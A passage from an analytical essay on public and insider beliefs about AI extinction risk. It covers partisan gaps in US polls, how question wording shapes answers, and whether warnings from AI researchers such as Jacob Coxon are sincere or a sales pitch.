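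More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much being right about 2030 should increase trust in either group's forecasts for 2100. Combining the two groups' forecasts in the meantime is a separate problem, which depends on what informed people should do when they disagree.

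## Opinion polls on AI extinction and political identity

Opinion polls survey the general public, few of whom have a forecasting record or eighty hours to spend on the arguments. In the United States, their opinions have begun to divide along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. In September 2026, the figures were 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives.

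Over those three years, conservatives went from 3 points ahead of liberals to 17 points behind, mostly because liberals became more worried. Worry among conservatives fell by only one point, which is small enough to be sampling error, so conservatives as a group did not turn skeptical. Something may still have kept them from growing more worried too.

Views of AI risk now differ by party too. YouGov polled Americans for *The Economist* on 18–21 September, ten days after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

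People can be concerned about a danger they consider very unlikely, so the 61% who said they were concerned may include some who think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely.

### Questions that divide the parties, and questions that don't

Other surveys have found much smaller political differences. In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society (*U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, 2026). They first described AI using examples such as self-driving cars and music recommendation apps, so many respondents were probably not thinking about extinction. A Pew Research Center analysis, reposted by the blog prorevnews as *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), reported a similar result from June 2025. Until then, Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats in Pew's series, which began in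 2021.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two rounds of interviews, in February–March and June–July 2026, about AI's expected impact and regulation. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling institute. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a campaign group. Two more YouGov polls from the first half of the year covered the speed of AI (2026) and the fear that some technology, not necessarily AI, will end the human race.

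| Answer | Pollster and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, in prorevnews, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI will be very or extremely risky for society | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
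| The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | YouGov, February–March 2026 | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
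| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC, in Labow, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| AI risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |

Most Republicans agree with most Democrats that AI is moving too fast and that the government has done too little about it. It is fair to call both opinions bipartisan, but a 22-point gap is still substantial. The gap on regulation was already 24 points in the spring, so it predates September. Americans have long disagreed about how much governments should regulate business, and a Republican who thinks Washington has done enough about AI may also think it has done enough about banks.

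Poll answers about regulation are a poor measure of how much people fear AI. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a consultancy's study of political messages, found that respondents supported six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included a "kill switch" for crises and stronger export controls on chips. Someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction could still want a kill switch because of hackers or export controls because of China.

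The two smallest gaps are also the two oldest, so the table mixes differences between questions with changes over time. The questions about speed are the best for separating the two, because pollsters asked them in similar words before and after the summer. Between early June and late September, the gap grew from 5 points to 22. If that change is real, more of it came from Republicans, whose share fell by 12 points, than from Democrats, whose share rose by 5. In YouGov's extinction figures, by contrast, nearly all the change was among liberals.

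Some of the growth may come from the change of pollster. In the AP-NORC poll, the three answers on speed add up to 99%, so hardly anyone avoided the question. Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a February poll in which 16% chose "not sure." Leaving out that option pushes undecided people toward another answer, perhaps the one that fits their politics. Pollsters also differ in whether they count independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

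The largest gap in the table is based only on the strongest answer to the question. The 29% figure for Republicans therefore excludes those who called the risks "somewhat serious", though they may also be worried. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% said they were concerned about human survival, but only about half of them were very concerned.

The AI Policy Institute's small party gaps also deserve some caution. It recruited people from web panels that anyone can join, and concern in its sample rose steeply with age, from 41% of those under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. Eom and colleagues, Pew and Annenberg all found younger adults more negative about AI than older ones, and Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) finds their worry still growing in June 2026. The institute asked a different question, which may explain the reversal, but a sample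 with an unusual age pattern could also have an unusual party pattern. One of its statements also combined two claims, that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it, so people who accepted only one could not answer accurately.

### Concerned, possible, likely

A question's wording affects the overall percentage more than it affects the gap between the parties. Respondents in the Quinnipiac poll could be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival with very little confidence that it will. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, cites a Politico poll from the same month in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Far fewer voters thought extinction was likely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered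 voters thought so in May and June.

One person could give all three answers without changing their mind. Suppose Elena puts the chance that AI will ever destroy humanity at 5%, the median in the AI Impacts survey of researchers. Depending on the question, headlines could count her among the 73% who are concerned, the 63% who think extinction is a real possibility, or the large majority who don't expect it.

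Polls that ask about likelihood also get different results. In the YouGov poll for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53% said AI was likely to destroy humanity, almost double Jain's figure. In an earlier YouGov survey about causes of human extinction, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 70% said the same of nuclear weapons and 62% of an act of God. Many respondents must have rated more than one cause this way, so they were probably using "somewhat likely" to mean that something could happen, not to estimate its probability.

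Naming AI may also raise the figure. AI is a technology, so everyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that a technology will. Yet only 41% of Americans told YouGov in February and March that they had this broader fear. Worry may have grown between March and September, or people asked about "a technology" may not have thought of AI.

Other questions cover harms far less severe than extinction. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, which could mean anything from a plague to financial loss. None of the questions above is limited to the next few years, so the polls show who is uneasy about AI but measure belief in an imminent danger only indirectly.

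### Signals from political leaders

The most familiar explanation for a new partisan gap is that people take cues from politicians they trust. President Trump has given a clear cue on AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that when leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown, he opposed it because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

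Trump's dismissal of the danger may have led some Republicans to conclude that it was exaggerated and made some Democrats more worried. Concern among conservatives went from 45% to 44%, but this doesn't show that he had no influence on them. News about AI might have raised concern by 15 points in every group, while his position lowered it by 16 points among conservatives. The same change could also have appeared if neither the news nor Trump had affected them.

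A dispute about slowing down that became prominent in September 2026 could explain why Republicans were less likely to think AI was moving too fast at the end of that month than in June, but not why Democrats were already 9 points more likely than Republicans in February and March to fear that technology would end the human race. If cues produced that gap, they must have been earlier ones, such as Trump's general attitude to the industry. The divide may have opened over the winter, since Clearer Thinking found no statistically significant effect of politics on overall concern about AI in October 2025. However, its sample of 403 people was too small to rule out a modest gap, and it asked a different question.

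Party leaders are also less influential on AI than on many other subjects. In July 2026, 51% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party's policies on AI. In the AP-NORC poll two months later, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. Even among people who identify with a party, only about half thought their own party would handle it better. People are less likely to follow a party's position on AI if they don't trust the party on the subject, although a Republican could distrust the party's record on AI and still listen to Trump.

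### China

Competition with China affects which AI policies people want. Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to consider competing with China a highly important goal for AI policy, and in the Politico poll, Trump's voters were especially keen to keep America's lead. The widest gap between the parties in the AI Policy Institute's poll was on restricting AI exports to adversaries, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats favored.

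Support for caution depends on whether a pollster mentions its downside. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Politico's respondents were split when asked to consider that slowing down might mean falling behind other countries. Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach over rapid progress that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China. That question mentioned China but did not say that being careful would mean falling behind.

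None of this directly explains a difference in fear of extinction. A Republican can believe that AI might kill everyone and still want America to build it first, perhaps because they think a Chinese system would be more dangerous. That person would reject a slowdown but count as concerned. The race with China would reduce concern only if people let the policy they prefer influence their estimate of the risk, and testing that properly would require experiments.

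Republicans generally don't expect AI to help the US compete with China, either. In Annenberg's spring interviews, only 4% thought AI would have a positive impact on US competition with China, and 40% thought the impact would be negative. The wording may have confused people, since "negative" could mean that America would fall behind or that relations would become more hostile.

### Distrust of companies and of the government

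Growing distrust of the companies developing AI could have made Democrats more worried, because someone who expects companies to cut corners has a reason to think an accident more likely. Pew's results on trust changed at about the right time to fit this explanation. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly. By February 2026, the figures were 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats.

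Distrust can also reduce worry. A person who thinks AI executives will say anything to attract investors may dismiss their talk of extinction as advertising, as Marcus partly does. In the first round of its research, Engagious told people they should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Democrats distrust the companies more, so if distrust made people dismiss these warnings, liberals should have found the argument less convincing than conservatives did. Perhaps a warning from an executive is more persuasive to people who expect executives to hide their products' dangers. Or liberals may have been more ready to accept the conclusion, whoever stated it.

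Confidence in the government has shifted further. In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats doubted that it could regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, under Trump, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. The reversal had begun by late March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, when 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats told Pew they trusted the US to regulate AI, according to Mahoning Matters.

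This could explain the gap without any difference in views about the technology. Whether AI escapes control depends partly on whether someone competent is overseeing it, and in both parties fewer people doubted the government when their own party held the presidency. A Democrat who put the risk at 5% under Biden might reasonably put it at 8% under Trump without learning anything new about AI. If this is right, the gap should shrink or reverse when a Democrat next becomes president. But distrust of the government and concern about extinction may have risen among Democrats for separate reasons.

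### Who calls themselves liberal

YouGov's figures for 2023 and 2026 describe everyone who used each political label at the time, and people change labels. In a group of 100 liberals, 42 might be concerned. If 19 of the unconcerned liberals start calling themselves moderates, and 19 concerned moderates start calling themselves liberals, the share of liberals who are concerned rises to 61% without anyone changing their mind about AI. The number of liberals stays the same, so the switch would not show up in the totals.

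But sorting this neat is very unlikely, since few people choose a political label because of AI. If the newcomers were only 10 points more likely to be concerned than the people they replaced, the same turnover would add about 2 points. People changing labels could therefore account for some of the 19-point rise among liberals, but probably not much.

The groups also differ in how much they use AI. In March 2026, 28% of very conservative Americans said they used AI regularly, compared with 18% of very liberal Americans, according to YouGov (2026). In Annenberg's summer interviews, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. If using AI caused all of that 25-point difference, having 10 points more regular users would lower the share of conservatives expecting a negative impact by about 2.5 points.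 Using AI may even increase concern about extinction. In YouGov's earlier extinction survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

### What interviewing the same people again would add

Nearly all these polls are repeated cross-sections, so pollsters question a new sample each time. Such polls can show that liberals in 2026 were more worried than liberals in 2023, but not which people became more worried, or whether they started to distrust AI companies before or after they started to fear extinction. All the explanations above predict a wider gap in September 2026, so finding one doesn't help much in choosing between them.

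Researchers could distinguish some of these explanations by interviewing the same people repeatedly in a panel survey. If people had only changed how they describe their politics, each person's concern about AI would have stayed the same. If Trump's opposition to a slowdown mattered, Republicans who knew about it should have become less worried than similar Republicans who didn't, and only after he announced it. If distrust of companies makes people worry about AI, those who had lost confidence in companies by one interview should be more worried by the next.

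Annenberg surveyed 1,241 people in both the spring and summer of 2026, as part of larger samples. Opposition to new local data centers rose by 11.8 points between the two full samples and by 12.5 points among those surveyed twice. The rise therefore came from people changing their minds, not from differences between the samples. Opposition rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Worry about AI can evidently spread across party lines, at least when it concerns something that may be built nearby.

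The share of people expecting AI's overall impact to be negative changed less by comparison, falling from 42% to 39%, which could be chance. Many people gave a different answer in the second interview (the correlation between their two answers was only 0.64), but the changes in each direction nearly canceled out. Some had reconsidered, and some may never have had a firm opinion. Polls that interviewed different people each time would have shown only the small change in the total.

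Annenberg did not ask about extinction, so its panel can't explain the gap in YouGov's figures. Even if it had asked, some doubt would remain, because an outside event, such as Coxon's resignation, could have increased both distrust and fear in the same people.

### Whether the pattern is American

Worry about AI seems to have risen in Britain too, so American party politics is probably not the whole cause of the rise. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in September 2026, after a week of warnings about AI. The warnings came largely from people at American companies, but Britons also heard them.

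Concern in Britain could have grown equally among Labour, Conservative and Reform UK voters, or mainly on the left as in the United States, and the national increase doesn't show which. If it grew mainly on the left, the American gap would be less likely to come from Trump's signals to his own party and more likely to come from something about liberal or conservative outlooks in general. Trump might still be part of the cause, since many people in Britain also have strong opinions about him.

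A good comparison would also need the same question in both countries. On 10 September, YouGov asked Britons whether extinction from AI was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect" (*Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human…*, 2026). That wording is closer to Politico's "real possibility" than to YouGov's American question about concern. Elena, with her 5%, might call extinction unrealistic and still be concerned about it, so a difference between the two countries could come entirely from the wording.

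### From a group average to one person's doubt

Even with the 17-point gap, a person's politics only weakly predicts whether they are concerned. In a group with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives and the levels of concern YouGov found in September, guessing that every liberal was concerned and every conservative was not would be right about 58% of the time. Guessing that everyone was concerned would be right about 52% of the time.

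Other personal characteristics don't predict people's concern about AI much better. Clearer Thinking's statistical model accounted for only 8% of the variation in concern. Only being a woman and being spiritual had more than a negligible effect, and both effects were modest.

You can correctly guess what someone believes and still not know why they believe it. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, who worries that AI will make people lazy and weaken their personal connections. The speed of AI development "doesn't really bother" her, which puts her in the large minority of Republicans who don't think AI is developing too fast. She explained that once a ball starts rolling, it picks up speed on its own. She may have absorbed that attitude from Republican politicians or formed it over decades of watching new technology arrive, and the 22-point gap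 between the parties would look the same in either case.

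## Whether people who voice or dismiss the fear mean what they say

Pollsters take people at their word, but in September 2026, when AI researchers warned of extinction, many commentators suspected them of advertising. An older objection is that people who really expected AI to kill everyone would do something more drastic than write about it. The public's sincerity is also open to question, because most American voters who say extinction is likely rank other political issues above AI. It can be just as hard to tell what skeptics mean when they say "I'm not worried."

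### Fear as a sales pitch

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the commercial version of the charge. AI is very expensive to build, and nobody yet knows whether it will be profitable. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock market listings at around a trillion dollars. Investors will pay that much only for an extraordinarily powerful technology, and a technology that could kill everyone sounds like one. Customers may likewise assume that software capable of wiping out civilization can handle everyday tasks such as email.

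Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls this "criti-hype", a term Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, agrees that stories of rogue AI impress investors, and doubts that the industry can be trusted to describe where its technology is heading. Seymour also thinks a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat. This is an objection to the theory behind the warnings, so its strength doesn't depend on whether insiders are sincere.

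On the right, critics more often say the companies want regulation, presumably because large companies can afford rules that would put small ones out of business. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture". On the conservative site HotAir, Strom (2026), in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, described the alarm as a bid for an industry cartel that would become too big to fail. He thought it also suited Democrats because they would get to decide what AI presents as reality.

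The more careful critics don't accuse anyone of lying. An honest warning can still help a company sell its product, and Serazio says the warnings are part of the sales effort "intentional or not". Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say. Marcus thinks talk of doom has made the companies richer, but he also accepts that insiders mean it.

It isn't clear that the warnings sell AI. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He wants to show how absurd the AI companies sound, but such an announcement would also be a strange way to sell trucks. Serazio could reply that the abilities that make AI dangerous also make it useful, whereas catching fire doesn't make a truck better at its job. He points out that hundreds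 of billions of dollars in investment followed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, but investors had also just seen ChatGPT. After Coxon resigned, City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* treated the warning as a problem for Anthropic's planned IPO, and the company responded by listing its safeguards and safety tests.

### What they said before it paid

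The claim that companies invented the fear is easier to test, because the warnings are older than the companies. Goedecke notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued in papers since at least 2008 that superintelligent AI could destroy all human life. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

Sam Altman's record is more ambiguous. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a blog post from February 2015, most of a year before OpenAI was formally founded, in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By June he was co-founding the company, and fear of AI was part of the case for it. The Obsolete Newsletter, which examined executives' statements in late 2024, found that Altman played the danger down as OpenAI came closer to making a profit. Just before the board briefly removed him in November 2023, he said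 he didn't think everyone would go extinct. A reader commented that it looked as if Altman had used the risk to win funding and dropped it when it became inconvenient. The newsletter's writer largely accepted that this was possible but guessed that Altman had meant what he wrote in 2015, finding the view unsurprising in someone like him a year after Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out. The timing of Altman's statements is consistent with either explanation.

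If fear of extinction helped technology companies in general, we would expect their chief executives to spread it, but the newsletter found that most did the opposite. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was not at all worried about AGI arriving. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose chips the whole industry buys, compared AI to a microwave oven. Of the leaders of the largest firms, only Elon Musk called AI an existential risk outright. This is good evidence against a conspiracy of big technology companies, but weaker evidence about a start-up that needs investors to believe in a product it has not built yet. Google, OpenAI and Meta also fought a California bill on AI safety in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to capture regulators. But Sacks's complaint was about Anthropic, and other companies' lobbying doesn't refute it.

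Resignations are better evidence of sincerity than statements because the person gives up a job. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four prominent departures or mass statements over safety before Coxon's. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

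These acts did not all involve the same risk or sacrifice. Signing a letter with a thousand colleagues, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, carries little risk. Leike soon joined Anthropic and Sutskever founded another AI company, so neither gave up well-paid work in the field. Coxon gave up more by leaving two months before his Anthropic stock would have started to vest. A Fortune commentary (2026) called for more detail from him but credited him for leaving the shares behind. He kept his equity in OpenAI, which would gain if talk of dangerous AI raised the value of the whole industry, although he had accused OpenAI too.

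Suppose a researcher who feared AI had a 5% chance of quitting over it before any shares vested, and one who was only pretending to fear it had a 0.5% chance. Such a resignation would then multiply the odds that the researcher was sincere by ten, raising a 50% probability to 91%. A chief executive's warning at a conference barely changes the odds, because a sincere executive and a cynical one might both give it.

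Some apparent sacrifices could also be self-interested. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. According to *Against credulous AI hype*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin took this as a serious sacrifice, worth perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars a year in revenue. The essay replies that Anthropic may have been building excitement, ahead of its stock market listing, for a model that wasn't ready to sell. In June Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale with added safeguards. The delay fits either explanation, since Anthropic could have used the two months to make the model safer or to finish the product.

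Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their words for the press and express fear in private. An employee at one of the leading companies told The Obsolete Newsletter that the concern was usually genuine in very private settings. If the fear were only marketing, people should express it more strongly in public than in private. Both reports come from industry insiders, who may be inclined to think well of their colleagues, but Coxon made his while attacking his employers.

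### The attacks on Coxon

Marcus disagrees with Coxon about extinction but defended him. He wrote that people, apparently on the right, were trying to assassinate Coxon's character. Marcus had seen false statements about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic, possibly from an inaccurate AI-written profile, and a thread that portrayed him as a Democratic operative without real evidence. Someone else called Coxon an entry-level employee, although he had already spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI.

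Marcus thinks Coxon's experience qualifies him to report what people at the two companies believe, but not to judge how a war between humans and machines would go. The attacks on Coxon mostly miss this distinction, since a junior employee or a Democrat can still report accurately that senior colleagues are frightened.

Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) later reported a more specific accusation. Unnamed sources said that a public relations firm, DEY., was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had said he was not working with third parties. One source said the firm had also booked interviews for Nate Soares in advance, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If this is right, Coxon was misleading about who helped him, and listeners would have reason to be more careful with other things he says about himself. But it would be much weaker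 evidence about whether he is afraid, because someone who sincerely thought that everyone was in danger would want the largest possible audience and might well accept professional help to reach it.

### "If you believed it, you would do more"

The argument from inaction is short:

1. Anyone who believed that AI would soon kill their family would take drastic action, such as attacking a data center.
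2. The people who say they believe this do not take drastic action.
3. Therefore they do not believe it.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and the second nearly always is. But a commenter on *If you really believed X, you would do violence about it* calls the argument weak because it needs several other premises. The first premise depends on at least four: that the drastic act would reduce the danger, that no milder act would reduce it as much, that the believer thinks the act is morally permissible, and that people act on their beliefs. If any of these is false, a sincere believer may do nothing drastic.

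The first two are doubtful. As Goedecke says, nobody can bomb every data center in the world. An attack on one would delay one company while its competitors carried on, and it would turn the public against the cause. *Are you saying we should panic?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that people who propose violence are usually skeptics who haven't asked whether it would work. They seem to think of violence as a way to express strong feelings. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop AI development by law and treaty, so someone who agrees with them has reason to write, lobby and give interviews.

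The moral premise is false for most of the people concerned. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, thezvi writes that with rare exceptions everyone in the debate agrees violence is immoral, and that they talk more about why it is useless because that is less obvious. A person who thinks it is wrong to kill an innocent stranger to save five others can consistently refuse to attack anyone over AI. The last premise fails in ordinary life, since plenty of smokers believe smoking is likely to kill them and keep smoking.

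Fortune (2026) reports that police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's house in April 2026, and that he had a manifesto warning of humanity's extinction by AI. Hardly anyone concluded from the attack that the danger was real. Some people online blamed "doomers" for it. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, argued more generally for toning the language down. A reader of *Only law can prevent extinction* thought such an attack could signal conviction, but could equally signal that the attacker, and by association everyone who shares the fear, was violently insane. Shapira, who fears extinction and hosts the show *Doom Debates*, invited anyone to come on and argue that people like him had called for violence. People who voice the fear are therefore accused of insincerity because they are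 peaceful, and also blamed when someone commits violence.

A milder version of the argument is harder to answer. People who think AI could kill everyone could at least stop building it, since any employee can legally quit.

Goedecke explains that many believers stay because they think an AI powerful enough to end humanity is also powerful enough to save it, and that people will survive in the long run only with its help. Some also expect the first system that can improve itself to pull so far ahead that its owners could stop all other AI research. On that view, whoever builds it decides what happens to everyone else, so a careful person should try to build it first. Seymour summarizes the reasoning as "The risk is the justification". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he mostly agreed with him, then released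 a plan under which the company would keep developing AI.

A sincere person could stay for this reason, but the reasoning is also very convenient for someone who wants to keep a well-paid and exciting job. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" at Anthropic about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. An employee who has talked themselves into staying may still be afraid. So most insiders' decision to keep working on AI is weak evidence about their sincerity, though it may be evidence about their judgment.

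### Conduct that would be evidence

People's behavior helps show whether they mean what they say only where a believer and a pretender would act differently. Retirement savings are a popular but poor test. The trailer for a documentary that Abrams describes includes the line that some people who work on AI risk don't expect their children to reach high school. Such a person might still pay into a college fund. If the chance of extinction within a decade is 15%, which would fit Hubinger's "more than 10%", a child still has a nearly 85% chance of being alive to use the money, and if extinction does happen, the parents won't be around to miss what they saved. Even someone who puts the chance at 50% should save less rather than stop saving.

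Bets seem to be better evidence of what people believe. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, which Yudkowsky agreed to repay with $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Caplan paid in advance because Yudkowsky couldn't collect after the end of the world. If Yudkowsky spends the $100 at once and doesn't care about interest, the bet is fair for him at a 50% chance of doom. But if he could earn 5% a year above inflation, the $100 would grow to about $189 in 13 years, and he would break even at a chance of only 6%. The stakes were also tiny, so a larger loan on the same terms would be stronger evidence, particularly if the borrower spent it.

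A company's choices are most telling when safety means losing money or its lead, and nobody would have noticed if it had chosen otherwise. Delaying a product for reasons it can't advertise, or supporting a law that would restrict it more than its rivals, is evidence that its fear is real. If it issues stronger warnings before each round of fundraising but stops when legislators propose a rule, the warnings look more like a sales pitch.

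People who dismiss the danger have interests too, and the same test applies to them. The Obsolete Newsletter, citing Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, recounts that Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world with AI. In 2016 he called the fear of an AI takeover more hysterical than valid. He may well have believed this, but he gave up nothing by saying it. A fundraiser for an AI safety charity who resigned after coming to think the danger was negligible would be a far better witness for the skeptics than Zuckerberg, just as Coxon is a better witness for the concerned than Altman.

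### Voters who expect extinction and rank other issues first

The poll of registered voters that Jain describes, from May and June 2026, tests the public's conduct, or at least its priorities. In it, 27% thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. 25% of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI. The other figures in the table follow from these by subtraction.

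| | AI among top two issues | AI not among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called extinction likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Did not | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7% of voters who thought extinction likely named AI as one of their top two issues, compared with about 5% of other voters, and rounding could account for the difference. Most of the voters who named AI did not call extinction likely, so they presumably cared about jobs, data centers or something else.

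Unlike attacking a data center, naming an issue to a pollster is legal and takes no effort or courage. The usual excuses for inaction don't apply, so the poll result needs another explanation.

One is helplessness. A voter might expect the worst, think no politician can prevent it, and choose issues on which voting seems to make a difference. But many voters seem to want politicians to act. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, people had to choose between pairs of approaches, and 63% preferred an outright ban on more powerful AI to no regulation. When the alternative to a ban was mandatory standards, 66% chose the standards. People can want a ban without expecting it to work, so some of them may still feel helpless.

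Another explanation is that the danger seems distant. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that it stays theoretical for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. As evidence, they point out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where workers are already the most exposed to AI. Jain compares this to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. The question about extinction, as reported, also gave no time frame, and a voter who expects extinction in 2150 can reasonably worry more about this month's rent. Asking about the next ten years would test this explanation.

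Voters may also use "likely" loosely, as many respondents to YouGov's survey on causes of extinction apparently did. If pollsters asked the 27% for a probability, many might say 5% or 10%. Distance and loose use of the word could explain most of the pattern even if everyone is sincere.

Answers also depend on how the question is asked. Alec Tyson, a pollster at Ipsos, said in a report carried by techyes (2026) that voters have only so much "oxygen" for top issues, and that a new one needs "a pretty acute or powerful concern" to break through. More than 60% of people in each party in Ipsos's polling wanted slower development of AI, yet AI did not rank near the top when Ipsos simply asked people what was on their minds. The low ranking is compatible with real concern, but it is hard to imagine a parent who expects to lose their children within three years putting anything else first.

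### Answers given for show

The remaining explanation is expressive responding. Someone angry at technology companies might tell a pollster that AI will probably kill everyone to show how much they dislike AI.

Political scientists have tested whether people mean what they say by paying them for accurate answers. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), Bullock, Gerber and colleagues asked Americans factual questions on which the parties tend to disagree, and offered some of them small sums for correct answers. The payments cut the gap between Democrats and Republicans by more than half. When the researchers also paid people for admitting that they didn't know, the gap fell by about 80%. So some partisans had given answers they didn't believe to support their side, and others had guessed in its favor. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) found that money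 or an appeal for accuracy reduced partisan bias in answers about the economy.

Later work made the finding less clear. Schaffner and Luks (2018), in *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?*, showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's first inauguration and at Donald Trump's, and asked which crowd was larger. About 15% of Trump's voters chose the photograph that plainly showed fewer people, an answer they can hardly have believed. Yet Berinsky (2018), in *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?*, found little expressive responding in people's endorsement of political rumors. Malka and Adelman (2023), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, point out that people who are paid for correct answers may give the answer they expect the researcher to mark as correct, whether or not they believe it. A smaller gap would then not show what people really think.

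Researchers can't pay respondents for correct answers about extinction, because nobody knows them yet. They could instead ask some respondents to take special care to be accurate, as Prior and colleagues did, or let them donate part of their payment to a group working on AI safety. Until someone does this, the case for expressive responding among the 27% is mostly a guess. Partisanship is a poor explanation, since party gaps on AI were still fairly small in early summer. Dislike of AI companies would fit better, because it is common in both parties. A simpler possibility, which the payments for "don't know" suggest, is that some of the 27% had no opinion until the pollster asked.

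Professed fear may also spread by imitation. Lichtenberg describes what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can amplify a true claim as easily as a false one. It can't explain a poll taken three months before Coxon resigned, but it may have contributed to the higher numbers that followed. People caught up in a cascade are sincere, but their confidence comes from hearing each other repeat the claim.

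### Belief without matching conduct

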